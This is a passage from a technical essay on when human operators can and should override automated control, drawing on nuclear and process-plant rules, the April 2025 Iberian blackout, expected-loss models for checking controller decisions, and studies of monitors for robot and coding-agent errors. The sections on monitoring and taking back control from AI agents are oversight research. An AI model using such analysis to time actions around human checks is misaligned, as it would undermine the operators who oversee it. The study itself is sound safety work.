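The 30-minute figure is the earliest time at which the safety calculation may assume that operators start to act. Suppose an analysis finds that they will be ready 12 minutes after the alert and that the action takes eight minutes. The plant's designers must still assume that the action starts at minute 30 and ends at minute 38, and the plant must be recoverable at that point. The 18 minutes between readiness and minute 30 are a margin for errors in the analysis. If the operators would need 35 minutes to get ready, the designers must use 35 as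 the start time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance, which ONR quotes, gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions out in the plant as examples of suitable minimum times. ONR has not adopted the 60-minute figure. When the control room sends someone to a valve, ONR's inspectors expect at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus realistic times for passing on the instruction, travelling and doing the work, which could total more than an hour. The US standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 also has separate time allowances for diagnosing an event and carrying out the necessary actions.

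The 30-minute figure is a design rule. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would give a different answer for each event and plant. The rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an upset begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. It pushes designers to provide safety systems big enough to handle an upset without operator action, for instance with a larger reserve of cooling water.

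The rule has limits for the same reason. Probabilistic risk studies use best estimates of the response time instead. ONR also accepts that 30 minutes may be too cautious for a simple task, such as a crane driver responding to an alarm. The driver is already concentrating on the load, can easily recognise the few possible faults, and always has the same remedy: stopping the crane. An operator judging whether a predictive controller's new temperature target is sensible has none of these advantages.

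### Shorter allowances in process plants

Process plants often allow less time. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, recommend more than five minutes for a response that operators can carry out entirely from the control room, and more than ten if someone has to work in the plant. They also advise allowing no more than half the process safety time. A plant that follows both rules cannot rely on a control-room response when the process safety time is ten minutes or less, or on a field response when it is 20 minutes or less.

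A response can meet these minimum conditions and still fail. The failed cooling pump has a process safety time of 12 minutes, which allows six minutes for a response, just above the control-room minimum. But the response in the table needs 22 minutes after the temperature reaches the alarm limit. Bridges and colleagues therefore require a plant to estimate the times for detection, decision and action and to check that their sum fits within the time allowed.

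They assume the decision takes five minutes if the alarm is unambiguous and the process simple, and ten if the operator has to work out the cause on a complex unit. In both cases they assume the operator has a troubleshooting guide to follow. They give no figure for a novel fault because they don't allow a plant to count on an operator's response to one. This is a serious restriction when a learned controller is in charge, because its mistakes may not resemble anything in the guide.

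Time pressure also makes errors more likely well before a response becomes impossible. In a scoring method that Bridges and colleagues adapted from US nuclear practice, the estimated error rate is ten times higher when the operator has only about two-thirds of the normal time, such as ten minutes for a response that normally takes 15. If the operator has more than twice the normal time, and more than 20 minutes, the estimated rate falls to between a half and a tenth of its normal value.

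### How much protection an operator's response provides

Safety engineers rate a protective layer by its risk reduction factor, which is one divided by its probability of failing when needed. If a cooling failure would cause an accident once in ten years, a layer with a factor of 10 reduces the expected rate to once in a hundred years.

The UK Health and Safety Executive's guidance, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas*, treats an alarm and the operator's response to it as a low-integrity safety function if the plant claims that they reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. If the plant claims a larger reduction, the alarm and response count as a safety instrumented system, and the stricter requirements of IEC 61511 apply. That standard permits a person to be part of such a system.

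The credit covers the whole chain from the sensor and the alarm to the operator and the valve. If the operator fails one time in ten, and the sensor and the valve each fail one time in fifty, the chain fails with probability

$$1-0.90\times0.98\times0.98\approx0.136,$$

which is a factor of only about seven. To reach ten with this equipment, the operator would have to fail no more than about 6% of the time.

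A factor of 100 is much harder to justify. Bridges and colleagues cite figures for nuclear control rooms that the human-reliability analyst Alan Swain published in 1983. By these figures, an operator has a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with at least ten minutes, and a 99% chance with 40 minutes. Even with 40 minutes, misdiagnosis alone would use up the whole permitted failure rate, leaving no allowance for equipment failure or for mistakes in carrying out the response. Swain's figures rest largely on expert judgement.

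Plants can collect better evidence by testing their operators. Bridges and colleagues describe drills at three chemical companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer, usually with little warning, handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing a critical alarm, then timed the response. The companies ran 98 tests covering 12 alarms, and every operator responded correctly within the time limit. The average response time for each alarm was between 2.2 and 7.0 minutes, and the limits were between 10 and 30 minutes.

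If all 98 tests are comparable, a run without failures implies, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3%. The evidence for any single alarm is much weaker, because the companies tested each one between five and 12 times, and it takes 29 tests without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. The card also spared operators from having to notice the alarm, which is hardest when dozens of others are sounding. The drills are therefore good evidence that trained operators can carry out a familiar response in a few minutes once they are paying attention to the alarm, but weak evidence about the whole process from noticing it to responding. Bridges and colleagues still put the practical limit for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm at about one failure in ten, or slightly better.

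### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed shortly after 12:33 that day, and more than 50 million people lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the collapse as the first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, the part of the alternating current's power that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high. A lightly loaded transmission line supplies reactive power and raises the voltage.

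The collapse unfolded as follows, according to ENTSO-E and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in the grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | A further 928 MW trips across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
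| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses |

Many of the generators that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused more trips. The first major trip came 27 seconds before the collapse, and the next came 19 seconds later. An operator who reacted as soon as the voltage began to rise would have had 84 seconds. The five-minute minimum for a process plant's control room is more than three times as long.

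*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica's own account, describes how operators had spent the previous half hour on a different problem. At 12:03 power and voltage began to oscillate, and the voltage fell as low as 375 kV at some points on the 400 kV network. The control room connected more transmission lines, cut planned exports to France by 800 MW, and switched the direct-current link to a constant flow. It also disconnected shunt reactors to raise the voltage. The oscillation returned at 12:16, and operators disconnected more reactors. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, and they connected more lines and reduced exports to France and Portugal.

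The measures damped the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage. With more lines in service and less power to export, each line carried a lighter load. Much of the reduction in output came from solar plants in the south. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less too. The disconnected reactors were no longer absorbing any.

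The voltage was climbing from 12:22, and operators began to reconnect the reactors by hand. By 12:32 they had about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity connected. ENTSO-E found that manual switching was too slow to connect the rest in time. The control room had also asked for a gas-fired power station in Andalusia to help regulate the voltage, but the station needed an hour and a half to start.

Interested parties dispute how much the earlier switching contributed. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) presents calculations from a study commissioned by the power companies Endesa and Iberdrola. In those calculations, for one substation in the south, the grid could have lost 1,268 MW of generation before the voltage rose out of control. If operators had reversed the line and reactor switching of the previous half hour, the margin would have been 2,964 MW. The three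 groups of trips in the table removed about 2,000 MW. However, the calculations leave out what the oscillations might have done without the switching. Red Eléctrica maintains that all of the switching was necessary and blames power stations that failed to regulate the voltage as the rules required. ENTSO-E's panel found that conventional power stations had given too little support and that manual reactor switching had been too slow, but it named no single root cause.

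The half hour before the collapse was about as long as the nuclear convention allows for thinking, but the operators had no clear sign of the danger. At 12:30 the voltage was rising but still within Spain's limits. According to pv magazine, the final report found that operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

The operators' own pace may have made the state of the grid harder to assess. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which Endesa and Iberdrola also paid for, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors and connected five lines. Programs that check whether a grid can survive its next fault typically run every five to 15 minutes, so their latest results are out of date after a burst of switching.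 The slow language models in the previous section have the same problem. EPRI could not establish which programs the Spanish control room was using.

Some of the automatic trips may have been wrong. When the transformer near Granada tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, according to slides from the expert panel in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). That was below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. According to EPRI, the voltage had risen too quickly for the transformers' automatic adjustment, which left the voltage on the lower-voltage side too high. The adjustment is slow by design, with delays that prevent unnecessary operation, according to the Cambridge energy researchers at EPRG (2026). ENTSO-E also found that many generators' protection settings did not match the rules or the needs of the grid. A person could not have sorted the justified trips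 from the false ones in 19 seconds, so the settings had to be right beforehand.

The panel recommends automatic switching for shunt reactors, which would remove the delay that kept operators from acting in time. But automation has to respond to the right problem. Spain and Portugal already had automatic schemes that disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls, and these worked as designed during the collapse. They could not stop it because the problem was high voltage, and EPRI notes that they may have made it worse.

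## When an override is worth its cost

An operator and an automatic system watching the same reactor can each miss a real fault or act when nothing is wrong. Which of them should decide depends on how often each makes these errors, how serious each error is, and how common faults are. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) combines these factors in a test based on expected value, the average result over many similar decisions.

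### Comparing the operator with the machine

Let $p$ be the chance that a fault is present. A decision-maker misses a fraction $m$ of real faults and raises a false alarm in a fraction $f$ of normal cases. A miss costs $C_M$ more than catching the fault, and a false alarm costs $C_F$ more than leaving a healthy plant alone. With the subscript $H$ for the human and $A$ for the automation, the human should decide if

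$$p\,m_H C_M+(1-p)f_H C_F \;<\; p\,m_A C_M+(1-p)f_A C_F.$$

Suppose the operator misses 20% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal cases, while the automation misses 30% and raises a false alarm in 1%. A miss costs 1,000,000, and a false alarm, which shuts the reactor down unnecessarily, costs 20,000. The operator has the lower expected loss only if the chance of a fault is above about 0.8%. Below that, the operator's extra false alarms cost more than catching the extra faults saves. The better choice can therefore change as the state of the plant makes a fault more or less likely, even if both sets of error rates stay the same.

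The false-alarm term is essential because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who rejected everything would detect every error. On the reactor, such an operator would catch every bad temperature target, but the plant would never get a new target.

### Adding the cost of delay

With an override, the machine has already made its choice, and the operator has to decide whether to spend time checking it. Let $p$ now be the chance that the automated decision is wrong. If it is wrong and goes ahead, it costs $L$. A check takes $T$ minutes, catches a fraction $d$ of wrong decisions and wrongly cancels a fraction $f$ of right ones. Each wrongful override costs $W$. If the action waits during the check, each minute costs $c$. Checking then lowers the expected loss if

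$$p\,d\,L \;>\; cT+(1-p)f\,W.$$

Having an operator check an automated decision is worthwhile when the check prevents more harm than the delay and wrongful overrides together cause.

In an invented example, the predictive controller proposes a new temperature target. A wrong target would cost 1,000,000, a wrongful override costs 20,000, and waiting costs 500 a minute. The operator's check takes ten minutes, catches 80% of wrong targets and cancels 5% of right ones. The condition becomes

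$$800{,}000\,p>5{,}000+1{,}000\,(1-p),$$

so checking pays once the chance of error exceeds about 0.75%, or one decision in 134.

At a 1% chance of error, ten of every thousand proposals would be wrong. The checks would catch eight of these and save 8,000,000. Waiting would cost 5,000,000 and about 50 wrongful overrides would cost 1,000,000, for a net gain of about 2,000,000. The checks would be worth making even though roughly six of every seven overrides would be wrongful. A manager who judged the operator only by the number of mistaken overrides would probably stop a profitable practice.

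The threshold is most sensitive to the cost of a wrong action. If that cost is 100,000 instead of 1,000,000, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above about 7.4%. If it is 10,000,000, the threshold falls to about 0.07%. Expected loss is an average, so a company that could not survive a single large loss would have reason to check at a lower probability. The rule assumes the chance of error is known, but it is difficult to estimate on a running plant, and real operators' error rates may be quite different from the ones assumed here.

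### Holding the action or letting it run

The operator may instead let the new target take effect and check it in the meantime. This removes the waiting cost, but part of the harm happens before the check ends. If a fraction $h$ of the harm can still be undone at that point, checking pays if

$$p\,d\,h\,L>(1-p)f\,W.$$

If the action goes ahead without waiting for the check and half the harm can be undone, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 0.25%. That is a third of the threshold for holding the action, because there is no waiting cost of 5,000 to recover. But each wrong target the operator catches saves only 500,000, so holding the action costs less overall when the chance of error is above 1.25%.

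If the chance that the target is wrong is above about 6.4%, rejecting it immediately is cheaper on average than waiting ten minutes for a check that misses one wrong target in five. Immediate rejection costs 20,000 if the target was right and nothing if it was wrong.

| Chance that the target is wrong | Response with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | Let it take effect unchecked |
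| 0.25% to 1.25% | Let it take effect and check it |
| 1.25% to 6.4% | Hold it and check it |
| Above 6.4% | Reject it without a check |

The human should be on the loop for cases in the second row and in the loop for those in the third. The best arrangement for the same controller can therefore change during a shift, such as when an unfamiliar feedstock arrives.

The lower thresholds leave out the value of the operator's time. If the operator could have spent those ten minutes on work worth 2,000, the threshold for checking a target that has already taken effect triples to 0.75%. Waiting can also cost much more than the lost production. If a right action responds to a real upset, and holding it for ten minutes adds a 2% chance of an accident costing 1,000,000, the expected cost of holding each right action rises by 20,000. The threshold above which holding is better than acting unchecked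 is then about 3.2%.

### How long a check should take

A longer check usually catches more errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives a simple model of this, in which the checker's false-alarm rate is fixed and the chance of missing an error is

$$m=\Phi\!\left(a-b\sqrt{I}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $a$ depends on the permitted false-alarm rate, $b$ is the size of the error, and $I$ is the precision of the evidence. The precision is the sum of the evidence available from the start, the contribution of any automated checker, and the person's skill multiplied by the number of inspection steps.

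Suppose all the precision comes from the operator's inspection and grows in proportion to its length. If a ten-minute check catches 80% of wrong targets at a 5% false-alarm rate, a five-minute check catches about 55% and a twenty-minute check about 97%. For a target held until the check is done, the best length is seven to eight minutes when the chance of error is 1%, about 12 minutes at 2%, and 17 to 18 minutes at 5%. Small departures from the best length make little difference. At a 2% chance of error, a 12-minute check is worth only about 200 more than a ten-minute one.

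### When the harm is done before the check ends

If the target has already taken effect, the value of a check depends on how much harm the operator can still undo. Keeping the other figures the same gives these thresholds:

| Share of the harm still avoidable | Chance of error above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| All | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.25% |
| A tenth | 1.2% |
| A hundredth | 11% |
| None | Never |

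In the last row the check saves nothing, but the operator still cancels 5% of correct targets, at an average cost of about 1,000 per check. A check may help with later decisions by revealing a faulty analyser, but it can't justify overriding this one. Protection has to come earlier, from holding the action, limiting what the controller may do, or installing an automatic trip. If the operator can reject the target at once but has no time to check it, rejecting it is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 2%.

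How much harm operators can still avoid depends on the available remedies as well as on timing. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this with simulated robot arms that move objects under the control of a learned model. They saved the complete state of the simulation at intervals and tried different interventions from each saved state. In one setting, 66 of 481 attempts failed. Only 14 of those failures included a point at which the robot would have had an estimated success rate of at least 50% by carrying on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, sometimes lowered and released the object, and drew back, raised the number to 34. In some other settings, the same recovery made success less likely.

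Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also worked out how many false alarms a monitor can afford if each alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. In simplified notation, the break-even false-alarm rate is

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,G}{K},$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ is the share of failures that the monitor catches, $G$ is the time cost saved by each catch, and $K$ is the full cost of a needless restart. The reactor rule without a waiting cost has the same form, with $hL$ in place of $G$ and $W$ in place of $K$.

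In simulated tasks, even an ideal monitor that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0% to 3.3%. A real monitor tuned for a 5% rate raised the average cost of a task above that of never intervening. The real monitors passed standard tests of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but were not worth using in any of the 15 comparisons based on cost. These figures don't apply to a reactor, because a failed attempt in the simulation only wasted time until a limit of 220 steps, so catching it saved little. Preventing an explosion would justify far more false alarms.

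### Authority that changes as time runs out

The reactor example has a fixed check time, but the time left to decide shrinks as an emergency develops. Inagaki analysed a case with an especially short deadline, an engine failure while an aircraft is accelerating for takeoff. The pilot must either stop on the runway or take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop below a speed called V1, which the crew works out for each takeoff, and to continue above it, because the remaining runway may be too short for stopping. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the warning, interpret it, decide and start to act.

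According to figures Inagaki cites in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), pilots reject about one takeoff in 3,000, and about one rejection in 1,000 ends with the aircraft running off the runway in an accident or incident. In 58% of those cases, the pilot had rejected the takeoff above V1.

Inagaki compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when an automatic system decides, given that a warning has sounded. The proof has five assumptions:

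1. The warning may be false.
2. The pilot needs time to recognise the warning, decide and act.
3. The pilot may take a true warning for a false one, or the reverse.
4. The pilot may be unable to tell whether the warning is true. A trustful pilot then treats the engine as failed, and a distrustful one treats it as working.
5. Wrong or late decisions have costs that depend on the situation.

The results depend on how close the aircraft is to V1 when the warning sounds.

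| Moment of the warning | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when only the automation can start braking in time | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when neither can start braking in time | The automation |

Far below V1, a short delay does little harm, and the pilot can recognise some false warnings. In the last row, the engine failed before V1, so the pilot may still try to stop without realising that it is too late. The automation's advantage in this case is that it continues the takeoff, not that it brakes faster. Inagaki rules out having the automation stop the aircraft while the pilot is trying to continue, because no pilot would accept it.

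In every phase, a distrustful pilot has a lower expected loss than a trustful one, and a pilot who doubts the warning does better to continue. This result depends on the possible losses in that particular decision. On a reactor, where stopping the feed usually leads to a safe state, stopping may be the safer response to doubt.

Inagaki concluded that conventional warnings do little to reduce accidents from rejected takeoffs. Pilots have to interpret an "Engine failure" message, because it means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. In the model, a pilot whose display gives the instruction directly does as well as the automation when neither can brake in time. Such a display does not settle who should decide when the automation can still brake in time but the pilot cannot.

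Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested the idea experimentally in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (1999). Messages reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. But such an instruction can go out of date within moments, and they argued this could affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves. They therefore proposed a display showing how soon the advice might change. According to Inagaki, better displays alone still did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority between the person and the computer did.

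A reactor's equivalent of V1 is the last moment when the remedy can still prevent the accident. In the earlier example of a failed cooling pump, the reactor reaches a dangerous temperature after 12 minutes and the second cooling supply needs about six to take effect, so the deadline comes about six minutes after the failure. That leaves only three and a half minutes after the alarm, and an automatic system should already have opened the valve by then. With the partly blocked line, the deadline comes after about 66 minutes, and an operator could reasonably have authority for most of that time.

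The same paper in Scerbo and Mouloua reports an experiment closer to industrial control. Thirty students ran a simulated central heating plant in which pipes sometimes leaked or broke. A leak called for a repair crew and a break for a shutdown, but the computer could report one as the other. Depending on the group, 100%, 90% or 70% of its messages were correct. In manual mode, the computer only gave advice. In adaptive mode, it could also send the crew or shut down the plant without the student's instruction.

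Accidents were far more common in manual mode. But false shutdowns became more common as the messages became less reliable, and Inagaki concluded that people should remain in control to avoid needless shutdowns. People lost less fluid than the adaptive system when faults were small, especially if the messages were reliable, but the adaptive system lost less when faults were severe, whether or not the messages were reliable. This fits the expected-loss rule, since delay does more harm when a fault is severe. However, the evidence comes from students on a simulator, and the paper gives statistical tests without accident counts, so a plant could not use it to set a threshold.

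The best division of authority also depends on what counts as a loss. In the steam-generator simulation described earlier, the veto window was quickest, but automatic execution without a veto put less mental load on the operator. The researchers could measure workload in several ways, including its peak, its average and the time it spent above a limit. If other alarms need the operator's attention, a somewhat slower procedure that leaves the operator free to handle them may be better overall.

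### Whether a person should always have the last word

Inagaki's proof conflicts with a common principle of human-centred automation, that a person must always keep final authority. Supporters argue that computers fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or bad data, and that a computer with the power to take control might do so at the wrong moment. Inagaki adds that operators would then have to monitor the computer constantly on top of their other work.

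Responsibility is another reason to let operators override automation. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) explains that people are usually in command because they are held responsible for safety. Amy Pritchett says that "the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome" (*Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Aerospace America). On this view, it would be unfair to blame operators for an accident they were not allowed to prevent.

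The argument from responsibility can also support the other side. Inagaki and Sheridan note that it may be unwise to blame a person who formally had full authority but too little time to use it. Pritchett warns that people are poor monitors, and that supervisors must often wait for trouble and then take over instantly in situations they rarely practise. In such a system, an operator with formal authority gets the blame but has little control over the outcome.

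Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure this difference between formal authority and actual influence. Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that describes uncertainty. Roughly, the person's share of responsibility is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's part is known. Suppose a controller proposes raising or lowering a temperature equally often, and an operator makes the final choice but follows the proposal 95% of the time. The operator's share is then

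$$-0.95\log_2 0.95-0.05\log_2 0.05\approx 0.29,$$

or 29%. If the operator follows 99% of proposals, the share is about 8%, even though nothing happens without the operator's approval.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to autonomous weapons and found that the human share is often low even when people have major functions, so they call general policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading. A low share isn't necessarily a fault, since an operator supervising an excellent controller should agree with it nearly all the time. The model leaves out time and assumes that everyone's error rates are known and constant. A plant can therefore use it to find out that an approval step has little influence, but not to decide whether that step is worth the delay.

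Inagaki and Sheridan use examples from driving to argue for letting the machine act first. They compare a computer that warns a driver to brake with one that brakes by itself. If the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of cases in which the driver hasn't braked, automatic braking prevents about 94% of accidents. A warning that drivers respond to 80% of the time prevents about 75%. But both systems also respond to dangers that don't exist, and needless braking is worse than a needless warning because it can cause a rear-end collision.

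In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, people readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that prevented them from changing lanes, although it avoided accidents better than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that forbids what they want to do. Their compromise is a steering wheel that stiffens but that a determined driver can still turn. If plant operators react similarly, they will probably object less to an automatic trip than to a controller that refuses their commands. However, the computer in the driving experiments never misjudged the situation, so the drivers never experienced being wrongly overruled.

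A strict rule of final human authority is hard to defend when the operator cannot act before the deadline. It is easier to defend when the operator has time to judge and the automation may be wrong in a way its designers did not foresee. People can also exercise authority in advance, by choosing when a trip should act and what it may do. For the shortest deadlines, Inagaki proposed a level of automation between giving the operator time to veto an action and reporting the action only afterwards. The computer announces what it is about to do and then does it. The operator can't stop the action but is less likely to be surprised by it.

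### When one error makes another more likely

So far, each decision has had its own chance of being wrong, independent of the last. Errors may instead come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, modelled this with a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events. In its simplest form, the rate of errors at time $t$ is

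$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}k\,e^{-\beta(t-t_i)},$$

where $\mu$ is the normal rate and the $t_i$ are the times of earlier errors. Each error adds $k$ to the rate, and the addition fades at speed $\beta$. The full model has two kinds of error, a false belief about the situation and an invalid action, and each can make the other more likely.

The real data in the study come from software agents. The researchers labelled errors in 163 coding sessions from GitHub, a code-sharing website, and tested their predictions on 78 sessions they had kept aside, which contained 52 errors. Predictions of when errors would occur scored 10.0 natural-log units higher when they took earlier errors into account (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which is about 20% more likelihood per error. Predictions also improved on a second dataset of 9,017 agent decisions, 270 of which were failures.

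These results support treating a recent error as a warning sign, at least for coding agents. They don't show that one error causes the next, since a difficult task could produce several errors independently. Yan and colleagues call the analyses exploratory. Their error labels are provisional, and they had already tried other versions of the model before settling on the larger test set.

The evidence here on when to take control comes entirely from a simulation. In it, a person can work on a project with AI assistance or leave the work to an autonomous AI. Using the person costs more, but the person can check the work, and Yan and colleagues assume that checking makes errors less likely to cause more errors. A learning program chose how much to check and how urgently to switch between the two arrangements. Its score combined project quality, instability during the project, and the costs of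 operation and handovers.

| Starting arrangement | Learned switching | Learned switching without timed error history | No switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in control | −93.6 | −95.0 | −98.1 |
| Human in control | −94.7 | −97.2 | −96.0 |

Switching helped in both cases when the program had a fading record of past errors. Without that record, a program that started under human control did worse than a person who kept control throughout.

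The amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the simulation started with the AI in control, the person had control for 46% of the time at the standard strength of clustering, 1% at half that strength, and 74% at one and a half times. A higher penalty for each handover made the program keep its starting arrangement for longer. An industrial plant would have to measure these quantities before using such a policy. The policy sets only the rate of handovers, so their exact timing is random. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which the model does not cover.

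The idea can still be combined with the reactor thresholds. Suppose the normal chance of a wrong temperature target is 0.5%, and each error raises it by two percentage points, an increase that halves every hour. The operator would normally let new targets take effect and check them afterwards. After one error the chance rises to 2.5%, so the operator should hold each new target until the chance falls to 1.25%, which takes about 85 minutes. After two errors in quick succession, the wait is about 145 minutes. After three, the chance briefly reaches 6.5%, high enough that the operator should reject the next target without checking it.

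This schedule works only if the operator knows about each error when it happens. Yan and colleagues make the same assumption, and note that if errors are detected late, they could accumulate before anyone takes control, which could make continuous supervision more valuable. On a reactor, the operator may not notice a wrong target until the composition analyser gives a result or the temperature reaches an alarm limit. New targets should wait for a check for 85 minutes after the first error. If the operator learns of that error an hour late, 60 of those minutes have already passed.

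## Signs that an automated decision may be wrong

The data that a plant already records often shows signs of a wrong temperature target before an analyser result or an alarm reveals it. For example, two thermometers may disagree, or a cooling valve may be at the limit of its travel. These signs do not prove that a decision is wrong, but each one changes the estimated chance of error and can raise it enough to justify a check.

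### Sensors that disagree

A second thermometer can reveal an error that a hundred readings from the first would not. The earlier thermometer has a bias of two degrees and noise of one degree. If the second is unbiased and equally noisy, the difference between single readings from the two has a standard deviation of about 1.4 degrees. With an alert limit of three standard deviations, or 4.2 degrees, a single comparison detects the bias only about 6% of the time. Averaging 16 independent pairs lowers the limit to 1.1 degrees and raises the detection rate to more than 99%.

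When two sensors disagree, an operator can't tell from their readings alone which is wrong. With three, the controller can use the middle value. If one sticks at a very high reading, the middle value is the higher of the other two, which is only about 0.56 degrees too high on average. This works only when sensors fail separately. Three thermometers under the same layer of deposit, or calibrated against the same faulty reference, will all give the same wrong temperature.

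Many plants have only one composition analyser, and a miscalibrated analyser caused the air-separation accident described in the next section. A plant can check a single sensor by monitoring the residual, $r_t=y_t-\hat y_t$, between its reading $y_t$ and a model's prediction $\hat y_t$. A large residual may mean that the sensor is faulty or that the model is inaccurate, so someone has to find out which.

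A small residual can also mislead, because many systems keep correcting the model's estimate with the same sensor. Suppose the true temperature is constant, the sensor drifts by 0.01 degrees per reading, and the system closes 20% of the gap between the estimate and the reading each time. The residual then settles at 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 degrees. After 200 readings the sensor is off by two degrees, but the residual is still small enough to look like noise.

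### A process model that no longer fits

If a predictive controller's model is accurate, its one-step forecast errors average zero and show no pattern. Errors that keep the same sign, or that grow with the size of the controller's moves, suggest that the plant has changed. CUSUM can add them up. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses an alternative that doesn't assume normally distributed noise. It compares the newest residual with $n$ residuals from normal running:

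$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of past residuals at least as large}}{n+1}$$

If only one of 199 past residuals is at least as large as the new one, $p$ is 2/200, or 1%. The method assumes the process was stable throughout, so reference data from winter could make an ordinary summer day look like a fault.

Feedback can hide errors in a controller's model. Suppose that in the model, opening the cooling valve by 1% lowers the temperature by 0.5 degrees, but deposits in the cooling jacket have reduced the effect to 0.3 degrees. While the controller makes 1% adjustments, its forecasts are wrong by only 0.2 degrees, which is too little to distinguish from measurement noise. When an upset requires a 20% adjustment, the forecast is wrong by 4 degrees. While the process is steady, the valve's usual position is a better clue. If the reactor used to stay at 80°C with the valve 40% open and now needs it 60%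 open, something has changed, even though the temperature is still on target.

Operators sometimes know about a change before it appears in the data. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes a controller for inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to a grid. The operator estimates how much capacity each damaged unit has lost and gives the controller that figure with a confidence factor between 0 and 1. This corrects the controller's model while the fast control keeps running.

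### Unfamiliar conditions and moves that do not fit together

A common measure of how unusual a situation is uses the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $x$ lists the current readings and control moves, $\mu$ is their average in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary and how they move together.

On the reactor, feed and cooling normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of, say, 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance, $D^2$, is about 4. If the feed is two above and the cooling two below, $D^2$ is 80, while 99.7% of normal data would fall below about 12. Separate limits of three standard deviations would miss this combination. *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation* (2026) applies more elaborate charts for many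 variables to the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, which has 21 predefined faults.

The measure can give false alerts at start-up or during a planned change of product, when unusual combinations are correct. It can also miss real problems. If a plant normally runs at either high or low output, the average lies between the two, so a state the plant never operates in can have a distance near zero.

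### A controller at its limits

Once the cooling valve is fully open, the controller can't stop a further rise in temperature. The system can estimate when the valve will be fully open by dividing its remaining travel by its recent speed, and warn the operator beforehand. A valve that is 85% open and opening by 1.5 percentage points a minute will be fully open in ten minutes at that rate.

The most profitable operating point is often at a limit, so reaching one isn't always a bad sign. A feed valve may stay fully open for weeks while the plant runs at maximum output. An alert is more useful if it triggers only when the cooling valve is at its limit and the temperature is still too high. After the temperature recovers, a PID controller that kept accumulating error while the valve was fully open will hold it open for too long and overcool the reactor, unless its designers have prevented this.

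### Why a model can be confident and wrong

Learned models that diagnose faults usually give a probability with each answer. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) notes that deep neural networks can predict accurately and still be poorly calibrated.

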